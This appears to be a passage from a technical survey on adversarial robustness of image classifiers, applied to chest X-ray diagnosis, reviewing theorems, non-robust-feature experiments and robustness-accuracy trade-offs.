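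Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with grey values between 0 and 1, so that each image is a point in a cube. Let $U_c$ be the highest probability density that class $c$ reaches anywhere in the cube. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to class $c$, a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

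$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the images were pure noise, $U_c$ would be 1, and 99.97% of them would be vulnerable at $\varepsilon=1$, a change of about one grey level per pixel in a 224 × 224 image. But the guarantee weakens quickly for more structured images. If each pixel of a class stayed within half of the grey range, $U_c$ would be $2^{50{,}176}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 74, which is about 85 grey levels per pixel. The guarantee is even weaker in the maximum norm. If each pixel can change by up to 8/255, the theorem guarantees nothing even for pure noise, because the formula gives a negative probability.

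Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images from $d$ normally distributed random numbers. If a change of length 1 in those numbers moves the image by at most $L$, and no class holds more than half the images, then at least 83% of images have an adversarial example within $2L$. When images are scaled to a typical norm of $\sqrt d$ and $L$ is 1, that distance is 20% of the norm for $d=100$ but only 2% for $d=10{,}000$. The theory also predicts that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of images, the guaranteed share of images for which the same change fools both is only $2\delta$ lower.

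These theorems define an adversarial example in different ways, which matters for medicine. Mahloujifar and colleagues count an altered image only if the classifier gets it wrong. Shafahi and Fawzi count any change of answer, so an alteration that erased the edge of the lung and correctly led to "no finding" would count as a successful attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studies problems whose geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable even for a classifier with no test errors.

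### Whether real images are concentrated

Gilmer and colleagues checked their explanation on handwritten digits. They found a region that holds 1% of the digits and lies, on average, 6.59 away from a random digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. Geometrically, errors could therefore have been about five times as far away as the network's were.

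*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate such limits from samples, and found a large gap between the limits and the performance of the best robust networks. Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved the estimates in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They searched for a flat cut through image space with at least 5% of CIFAR-10 images on one side and as few others as possible within 8/255 of it. The best cut had 5.2% on one side, and widening that side by 8/255 brought the total to 6.3%. A classifier that made all its errors on that side would have a robust accuracy of 93.7%, about 20 percentage points above the top-ranked network on *RobustBench*. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of fragility on these benchmarks. The 2026 text *From Approximation to Emergence* also says that the sphere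 bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Adversarial training is further evidence against concentration as the main cause. On the spheres, errors can move farther away only if they become rarer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues makes more than twice as many ordinary errors as the standard network, yet its robust accuracy is 44 percentage points higher. The bound of Fawzi and colleagues is also far above measured robustness. It implies that a quarter of CIFAR-10 images have an adversarial change no larger than 10% of the image's norm. In measurements, changes of at most 0.02% of the norm fooled a standard network on a quarter of the images, and changes of at most 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained network on the same fraction.

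The 93.7% figure describes a hypothetical classifier that is given the correct answers, and perhaps no training method could produce one. The calculation also assumes that changes within the budget never alter the correct class. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) re-estimated the ceiling by requiring the errors to fall on images whose labels people find uncertain, a restriction that can only lower it. Both issues could matter more for X-rays, where radiologists may disagree about a faint line. Prescott and colleagues tested only digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs.

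### Human vision and inevitability

The robustness of human vision is consistent with the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, but it limits where the theorem's assumptions can hold. They point out that if people need large changes to an image before they make mistakes, then no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images, because people would then be fragile too. Their own generators used 100 random inputs, few enough that the bounds do not conflict with human robustness.

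In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a limit on robustness that requires no assumption about the data and therefore also applies to people classifying images. Suppose a class contains at most half of all possible greyscale images of $n$ by $n$ pixels. For any $c>0$, changing at most $2+cn$ pixels in each image can move more than a fraction $1-2e^{-2c^2}$ of the class's images out of it. With $n=224$ and $c=1.5$, changing at most 338 of the 50,176 pixels is enough for about 98% of the images.

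Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a screen but skips anything that looks like static. The labelled images then form such a class, so small changes must be able to make most of them meaningless. Line drawings show how this is possible, since a few dark strokes can make a parachute appear on a photograph or even on random noise. In an X-ray, changing 338 pixels is enough to draw or erase a thin line along the edge of a lung, and a radiologist should change the diagnosis in response.

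The theorem gives every possible image equal weight, and almost all possible images look like noise. Real X-rays are such a tiny share of them that they could all be among the 2% that resist the change. The theorem also allows a pixel to go from black to white, which a limit of a few grey levels per pixel would rule out. It proves that every classifier must react to some small changes, but not that these include changes a radiologist would ignore.

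### Too few training images

A robust classifier might exist but require more data than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, demonstrated this in a simple model. An input consists of $d$ numbers and belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$:

$$x=y\theta+\sigma z .$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed pattern with $\|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d$, so the signal in each number is typically about 1 in size. The noise $z$ is normal and independent from number to number, and $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

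The X-ray has $d=50{,}176$ pixels. Suppose every entry of $\theta$ is $\pm1$ and $\sigma=7.5$. A learner given a single example can use $w=yx$ as its weights and classify new inputs by the sign of $\sum_i w_ix_i$. For a new input of class $+1$, the signal contributes about 50,176 to this score, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 12,700. The score therefore has the wrong sign for only about one in 25,000 inputs, even though the noise in each entry of $x$ is 7.5 times as large as the signal.

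By the linear argument, changing each number by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Most of each weight is noise from the one training example, so the weights average about 6 in absolute value when they should be 1. A change of only 0.17 per number is enough to fool the classifier on half of all inputs. If the weights matched $\theta$ exactly, the change would have to be almost 1. Averaging $m$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt m$. With 56 examples, the noise is as large as the signal, and the change needed to fool the classifier on half of all inputs rises to 0.86. The number of examples needed is therefore on the order of $\sigma^2$, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is at its upper limit. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the same $\sqrt d$ requirement for this averaging classifier.

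Multiplying the size of a hospital's dataset by $\sqrt d$, which is 224 for a 224 × 224 image, would be a mistake. The model assumes independent noise in every input value, whereas neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are strongly correlated. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits had already suggested that correlated extra pixels do not make a linear classifier easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for the limit on all classifiers. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels doubles both the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier and the norm of the image, so their ratio stays the same.

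Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each. Networks classifying the photographs were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs. Raising the resolution of an X-ray should therefore affect fragility only if the new pixels add independent variation.

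### Too few weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a limit from the size of the network. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the L2 size of the input change that causes it. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training images of $d$ numbers each. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) restates the law, the Lipschitz constant must then be at least on the order of

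$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A network needs roughly $n$ weights to fit $n$ labels, but roughly $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the input dimension. The law assumes that the labels contain noise and that the network fits them closely enough to have memorised some of it. It also assumes that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution, or a mixture of such distributions, and that the weights are not extremely large.

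The reasoning has three steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

1. On concentrated data, a smooth function is nearly constant. Its values typically vary by only about $\mathrm{Lip}(f)/\sqrt d$.
2. Such a function is very unlikely to match $n$ random label errors. The probability is about $e^{-nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2}$.
3. A network with $p$ weights can represent about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the errors, $p$ must be at least about $nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2$, which rearranges to the law.

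For 1,000 X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels, $nd$ is about 50 million. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights. If the unknown constant is 1, the bound for this network is about 1.4 with 1,000 X-rays and about 14 with 100,000. These figures show how the bound scales with the data, but they do not predict how robust a particular network will be.

The law does not apply without label noise. In the two-spheres example, a program can classify any number of points correctly and smoothly by comparing each point's distance from the centre with a single threshold. The law would also not apply if a hospital corrected mislabelled X-rays or stopped training before the network memorised them. Even a network with enough weights may not be robust, because training may not find the smooth solution.

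Later work has changed several of the law's conditions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops the concentration assumption and concludes that a number of weights proportional to $n$ may be enough for general data. One of its bounds grows as $n^{1/d}$, which is about 1.0001 for 1,000 X-rays, so the bound has almost no practical effect.

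### Computational limits

Finding a robust classifier could take too much computation even when one exists and the data contain enough information to identify it. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Bubeck and others that, if robust classifiers exist, relatively few examples contain enough information to find one. This is compatible with the $\sqrt d$ result, since 56 examples, though more than one, are still few. The proof also means that a failure to train a robust network on a large dataset does not prove that more data are necessary.

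Computation can also limit the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker needs only some error within the allowed size of change. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time when the parts of the input vary independently. For ordinary networks, PGD usually finds errors quickly, so computational difficulty offers them little protection.

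### Predictions for a small medical dataset

In all of these theories, robustness is harder to achieve when data are noisy, varied and high-dimensional, but the theories imply different remedies for a hospital with 1,000 labelled X-rays.

| Theory | More training images | Higher resolution | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Help only by reducing ordinary errors | Matters only if the new pixels vary independently | No direct effect |
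| Gaussian model | Help directly | Requires more images if the new pixels have independent noise | Not part of the model |
| Model-size law | Require more weights if the network memorises their label noise | Requires more weights if the data stay concentrated in the larger space | Permits a smoother fit |

The Gaussian model predicts that the hospital's network will be fragile because it has too few images to average out the noise. The model-size law predicts that a small dataset is easier to fit smoothly, since a network of ordinary size has nearly enough weights to do so. Both predictions can hold because Schmidt and colleagues study performance on new inputs, while Bubeck and Sellke study how smoothly a network can fit its training labels. A network could therefore fit 1,000 X-rays smoothly and still have learned the wrong pattern.

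To separate the two explanations, an experiment could first vary only the number of weights, as some studies of medical networks have done, and then add carefully checked X-rays without changing the network. A third test would add images with unreliable labels. The Gaussian model has no label errors, so it gives no reason to expect such images to hurt, but under the model-size law, memorising them makes the network less smooth.

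### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues, in work from March 2026, look for the source of fragility in the trained network instead of the data. For each class, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

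$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and equals the number of dimensions if it is spread evenly.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second method, based on each sample's two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet50, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most of the network's samples look like noise to a person.

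To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model the class region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image $x$ to the ellipsoid $\mathcal E$ is approximately

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal E)^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2 .$$

Each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no width adds an average of $1/6$ to the squared distance between an image and the ellipsoid, because $1/6$ is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the other $d$ directions, the image typically lies $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid's effective radius $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ covers part of that distance. As $d$ rises, the first contribution, $(D-d)/6$, falls and the class region comes closer to every image.

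With $D=3{,}072$, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Their formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Both 50 and 11 are well above the largest squared L2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows, which is about 3. The ellipsoid model therefore correctly predicts that the distance falls as the ellipsoid's dimension rises, but it does not by itself produce adversarial examples of the usual size.

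The team tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions that were farther from random noise and lower-dimensional, with a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. A similar pattern held on ImageNet. This evidence is correlational, and besides size and training data, the networks may differ in how much they rely on non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that a small change can reverse. High dimension also does not always lead to low robustness. One network has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratio for the class "frog" is 3,016, almost as high as the standard network's.

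The comparison with people is less secure, because people recognise many images of a class that a collection of photographs leaves out. For example, they still recognise a cat under faint noise, which can change the image along any of its 3,072 dimensions. But faint noise has little effect on the participation ratio. If photographs of a class have a ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises the ratio only to about 10.3. Noise as strong as the photographs' own variation raises it to about 40.

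A bigger problem is that the two sets of samples have different starting points. The network's samples begin as random noise, which already has a ratio near 3,072. If a small change makes the network confident, the samples stay close to that noise and keep its high dimension. Dai and Gifford's parachute shows that people also recognise objects drawn over random noise, and a collection of such images would have a very high ratio too. A fair comparison would start people and networks from the same noise and measure how much change each needs before accepting the class. Comparisons between networks avoid this problem because all of them start from noise. But the dimension and the distance then partly measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

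Salvatore and colleagues did not measure any medical classifiers. To apply their method to the pneumothorax network, researchers would have to sample the images it confidently labels "pneumothorax" and "no finding", then compare them with X-rays that radiologists accept as examples of each. The radiologists would have to judge altered X-rays as well as ordinary ones, because hospital images alone do not show how much an X-ray can be altered before its diagnosis should change.

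## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Salvatore and colleagues found that a standard network will confidently assign a class to images that look like noise to a person. This may be because some of that apparent noise carries information about the class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary photographs contain many patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see. They argued that networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and that an attacker fools a network by changing them to indicate a different class. If this is right, the pneumothorax network may be fragile because it has learned its task well, using everything in the X-rays that predicts the label, including patterns a radiologist cannot see.

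### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0 .$$

It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every image:

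$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case average is below zero, so after the attack it points to the wrong class on average.

Suppose a measurement of the lung edge averages +1 in X-rays with a pneumothorax and −1 in those without, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A faint texture averages +0.05 and −0.05 in the same two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each. After scaling, the texture is the better predictor, with a usefulness of 0.93 compared with 0.71 for the lung edge. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.1, the usefulness of the texture falls to −0.93, while that of the lung edge falls only to 0.64.

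If the two measurements vary independently within each group, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance. The lung edge gets a weight of 1 and the texture gets 125. This classifier is right on 99.6% of unaltered X-rays and 2.3% of attacked ones, while one using the lung edge alone would be right on 84% and 82%. The texture hardly varies within each group, yet it carries most of the information. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also relied on a direction in which X-rays hardly vary, but in their account that direction carried no information. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for normally distributed classes like these, that adversarial training gives low-variance directions less weight, as if they were noisier than they are.

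### Training on labels that look wrong

The formulas do not show that real images contain such features. To find out, the team ran an experiment on CIFAR-10.

1. Train a standard network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a random target class for each training photograph and use PGD to push the network's answer towards it. The L2 budget was 0.5, equivalent to about 2.3 grey levels in every colour value.
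3. Label the altered photograph with the target class. A dog that the network now takes for a ship goes into the new training set as "ship", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these altered photographs and their new labels only.
5. Test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

If the changes exploited quirks specific to the first network, the second should have learned nothing about real ships and scored about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0%.

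Even with random targets, an image of a dog altered towards "ship" may pick up a very faint trace of a ship's visible features, and a network can learn from such traces if they are consistent. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on the same altered images, using only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on untouched photographs, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features.

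A stricter version of the experiment removes the loophole by relabelling every class as the next one on the list, so that all cats become "deer" and all deer "dog". The visible features now consistently indicate the wrong class, so a network that learned them would do worse than chance on ordinary photographs. The network trained on this data still scored 43.7%, or 33.4% when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment. Goh's robust features gave only 6.81% in this version. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, the score fell to 5.8%, as expected if such a network has few non-robust features to reverse.

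Eric Wallace also objected that the second network may just be copying the first through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that networks with other architectures also learn from these images, so the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights. If it copies features, they must be useful on real photographs, or the network would fail when tested on them.

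The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Of five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples built on the original network. The dimple model did not explain which of the many directions off the image surface separate networks would share. The experiment suggests that they share certain directions because those directions help with the task.

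Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that someone who could imperceptibly alter every training image could make a network swap classes in a chosen way. The labels would still be correct, so a hospital that checked only the labels would find nothing wrong. The CIFAR-10 result implies that this would work on 43.7% of test photographs.

### Removing the patterns from the data

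Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated one until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same output for both. The altered images keep the patterns that the robust network uses, but any other pattern should no longer match the labels. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way.

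| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, rebuilt images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

This is close to the intervention a causal claim needs, because it changes only the data, not the training method. Changing the data closes just over half the gap between ordinary and adversarial training at the smaller budget and less than a third at the larger one.

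The effect is weaker still in the maximum norm. Under attacks of size 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy for a network trained on rebuilt images and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the first network had again learned non-robust features. A network can detect a visible pattern by adding up many fragile details, so training it on data with only visible patterns does not ensure that it detects them robustly.

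### The experiment on medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The tasks covered tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT slices and breast ultrasound. The experiment changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, and to a specialist the altered images would look unchanged but mislabelled. Networks trained only on these images scored well above chance on all five tasks. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue slides (PathMNIST), where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), where chance is 50%.

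The team then trained networks adversarially to see how they would perform when relying mostly on robust features. They tested these and the standard networks on ordinary images and on images degraded by blur, noise, contrast changes and compression.

| Balanced accuracy | PathMNIST (tissue slides) | OctMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ordinary images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
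| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Standard training, degraded images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial training, degraded images | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 57.45% | 59.00% |

Under AutoAttack, the standard networks' accuracy fell to almost zero. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five tasks, and raised it on degraded images by 8 to 33 points for most tasks. On PathMNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse on degraded images than under AutoAttack. Blur can change an image by much more than 4/255.

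PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, because the adversarially trained network was not the best on degraded X-rays and the network trained only on non-robust features did well on them. Patterns that a targeted change of four grey levels can reverse may therefore survive ordinary blur and noise.

These results are stronger evidence that medical images contain predictive non-robust patterns than of what those patterns do. Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so leakage of the kind Goh measured could account for part of the scores. Leakage could not explain the PneumoniaMNIST score if the target always differed from the true class, because the dataset has two classes and every label would then be swapped. The gain on degraded images is hard to attribute to features alone, since adversarial training changes the whole network. But the networks trained only on non-robust features generally lost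 accuracy on degraded images much as the standard networks did, which supports attributing the gain to features.

The study used one architecture and 32 × 32 pixel images. Reducing a 224 × 224 X-ray to that size averages each 7 × 7 block of pixels into one, so a lung edge one pixel wide keeps only a seventh of its contrast. Many fine signs of disease would be lost before training. The corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues note that training on similar corruptions might narrow the gap. They did not test images from another hospital.

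### In the data or in one way of learning

All these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three methods: contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image; masked modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove added noise. They trained each on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations.

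On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, learning with labels reached 64.5% of its original accuracy when the images were replaced with their non-robust features. The figure for a diffusion model was 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% for learning with labels and 86.1% for the diffusion model. Adversarial examples built for one way of learning rarely fooled networks trained in another. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are closer to a planted mark that a network has learned to associate with a class than to a real property of the object.

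That conclusion sets a high standard for what counts as a real feature. A method that fills in missing patches is rewarded mostly for getting large structures right, so it could ignore a faint texture that is a good sign of disease. Still, the result shows that the importance of these patterns depends on how a network learns. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that some of the features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

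Nakkiran objected to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real images. One example is the tilted classifier $u+10v$, which adds a faint texture $v$ to the lung edge $u$. An attacker can reverse the classifier's output by changing $v$, so the classifier counts as a useful non-robust feature even though $v$ carries no information.

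The stricter relabelling experiment can distinguish this case. Reversing $u+10v$ by changing $v$ leaves the lung edge matching the original class, so a new network trained on the swapped labels would learn to associate the lung edge with the wrong class and then fail on untouched X-rays. Engstrom and colleagues made this argument in reply to a similar construction by Goh. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore supports the claim that the altered patterns themselves carry information about the class, which is stronger than what the definition requires. No one has yet shown this for MedMNIST tasks with more than two classes, because the published experiment used random targets.

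### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Some adversarial examples do not use informative patterns. Nakkiran built such examples by changing a photograph so that one network gave the target class while ten others, trained from different random weights, still gave the correct one. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the examples fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. When he repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with the new examples, the second network classified only 2.5% of untouched photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD examples.

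He also made a task in which no fragile pattern helped predict the label. Each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel made it fail on almost every test image. Bubeck and Sellke's law gives a reason to expect this, since fitting label noise forces a network to be less smooth.

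How common such examples are depends on the attack budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network and measured how far each successful change moved the average output of four other networks trained the same way. A value of 1 means the change moved that average as far as replacing the image with one from the target class would. They call examples with values near 0 "adversarial bugs".

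| Budget | Successful examples with a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the perturbation budget usual for CIFAR-10 (8/255), nearly all the adversarial examples exploit patterns that other networks also use, whereas at one grey level (1/255), most exploit weaknesses of the particular network. The measure would count a real pattern as a weakness if only the attacked network had learned it, so the shares attributed to weaknesses may be somewhat too high. The figures could differ for X-rays, but medical studies at 1/255 and 8/255 may well be measuring different problems.

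The two problems respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, it cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under that attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at 0.013, or about three grey levels, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Bugs are also easy to disturb. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of examples designed not to transfer to the correct class, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples remained misclassified.

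### Why robustness can cost accuracy

If a network gains accuracy from patterns that an attacker can reverse, it should become less accurate when it stops using them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this in a simple model. Each input has one strong feature that matches the class $y$ with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

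Let the strong feature be the lung edge, which indicates the correct class in 95% of X-rays. Add 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the class. One weak feature alone is right only 51% of the time. Their average, though, has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so it lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero:

$$\Phi(3)=99.87\% .$$

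If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and accuracy drops to $\Phi(-3)=0.13\%$. The shift is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. A classifier that used only the lung edge would be 95% accurate with or without this attack.

A cleverer combination of the features does not avoid the problem. Take any classifier that is 99% accurate. The lung edge is misleading in 5% of X-rays, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of those, because that would already use up its 1% error. On the rest, it has to follow the weak features against the lung edge. Now attack an X-ray in which the lung edge is correct. Once the weak features have been reversed, the image is statistically identical to one of the misleading cases from the other class. The classifier follows the weak features again and is wrong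 at least four times out of five. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, a classifier with error rate $r$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,r .$$

For a classifier that is 99.87% accurate, the limit is about 2.6%. More data would not raise it, unlike in Schmidt and colleagues' model, where a few dozen extra examples removed most of the fragility. The limit depends on how reliable the strong feature is. If the lung edge were right in 99% of X-rays, the theorem would permit a classifier with 99% clean and 99% robust accuracy.

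No one knows whether a classifier for real medical images can be both robust and very accurate. Tsipras and colleagues assume that none can, and they note that people, who are usually offered as the counterexample, score below networks on some benchmarks. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier does exist. Ordinary training on that task still produces a fragile classifier, but adversarial training produces the robust one with no loss of accuracy.

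Non-robust features can also mislead standard networks without any attack. *Natural Jammers* reports a set of unaltered test photographs on which robust networks outperform standard ones for this reason. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because each one an attacker flips raises the loss, and that their removal affects how networks store the remaining features.

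### Attempts to avoid the trade-off

On photographs, robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than standard ones, though the gap has shrunk. Bunzel compared the ten most robust networks on each of four benchmarks with the best standard network trained without extra data. The robust networks' average clean accuracy was 5.7 to 21.2 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the robust model that came closest was 4.27 points less accurate than the best standard network, and it combined a robust classifier with a non-robust one. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle, and lists extra unlabelled data among the methods that ease it.

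The main medical evidence that the cost is avoidable comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. Their method changes batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's responses using their average and spread across a batch of images and then applies a learned scale and shift. Ordinary and adversarial images produce different responses, so the team gave each kind its own normalisation layers. All other weights $\theta'$ are shared:

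$$\min_{\theta',\gamma,\gamma'}\ \mathbb E\Big[L(\theta',\gamma;x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta',\gamma';x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ belongs to the layers for ordinary images and $\gamma'$ to those for adversarial ones. The training budget was 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels.

With a single set of normalisation layers, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on knee MRI and lung CT, where the team had a few thousand images each. The drop was smaller on CheXpert, from which they used 191,027 chest X-rays. With two sets, AUC, sensitivity and specificity showed no significant difference from standard training. For pneumothorax, the network with one set did about as well with a tenth of the X-rays as with all of them, while the network with two sets kept improving with more data. The exception was pneumonia, present in only 2.4% of the X-rays, where both adversarially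 trained networks were less accurate and less stable than the standard one.

The comparison could easily have missed a moderate loss in performance, because the CheXpert test set had only 202 X-rays and the team required $P<0.001$ to call a difference significant. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with two sets performed close to the standard one but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. The budget was also less than a third of the 4/255 that Mouton and colleagues used, and a smaller budget leaves more features usable.

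A more basic difficulty is that the accuracy and the robustness come from different normalisation layers. A hospital cannot tell from an incoming X-ray whether someone has altered it, so it would have to choose one set of layers for every image or find a reliable way to detect attacks. Han and colleagues found that, with the layers for ordinary images, the network's internal responses resembled those of a standard network. Their method shows that adversarial training need not make a network worse on ordinary X-rays, but it does not show that one fixed classifier can have both full accuracy and robustness.

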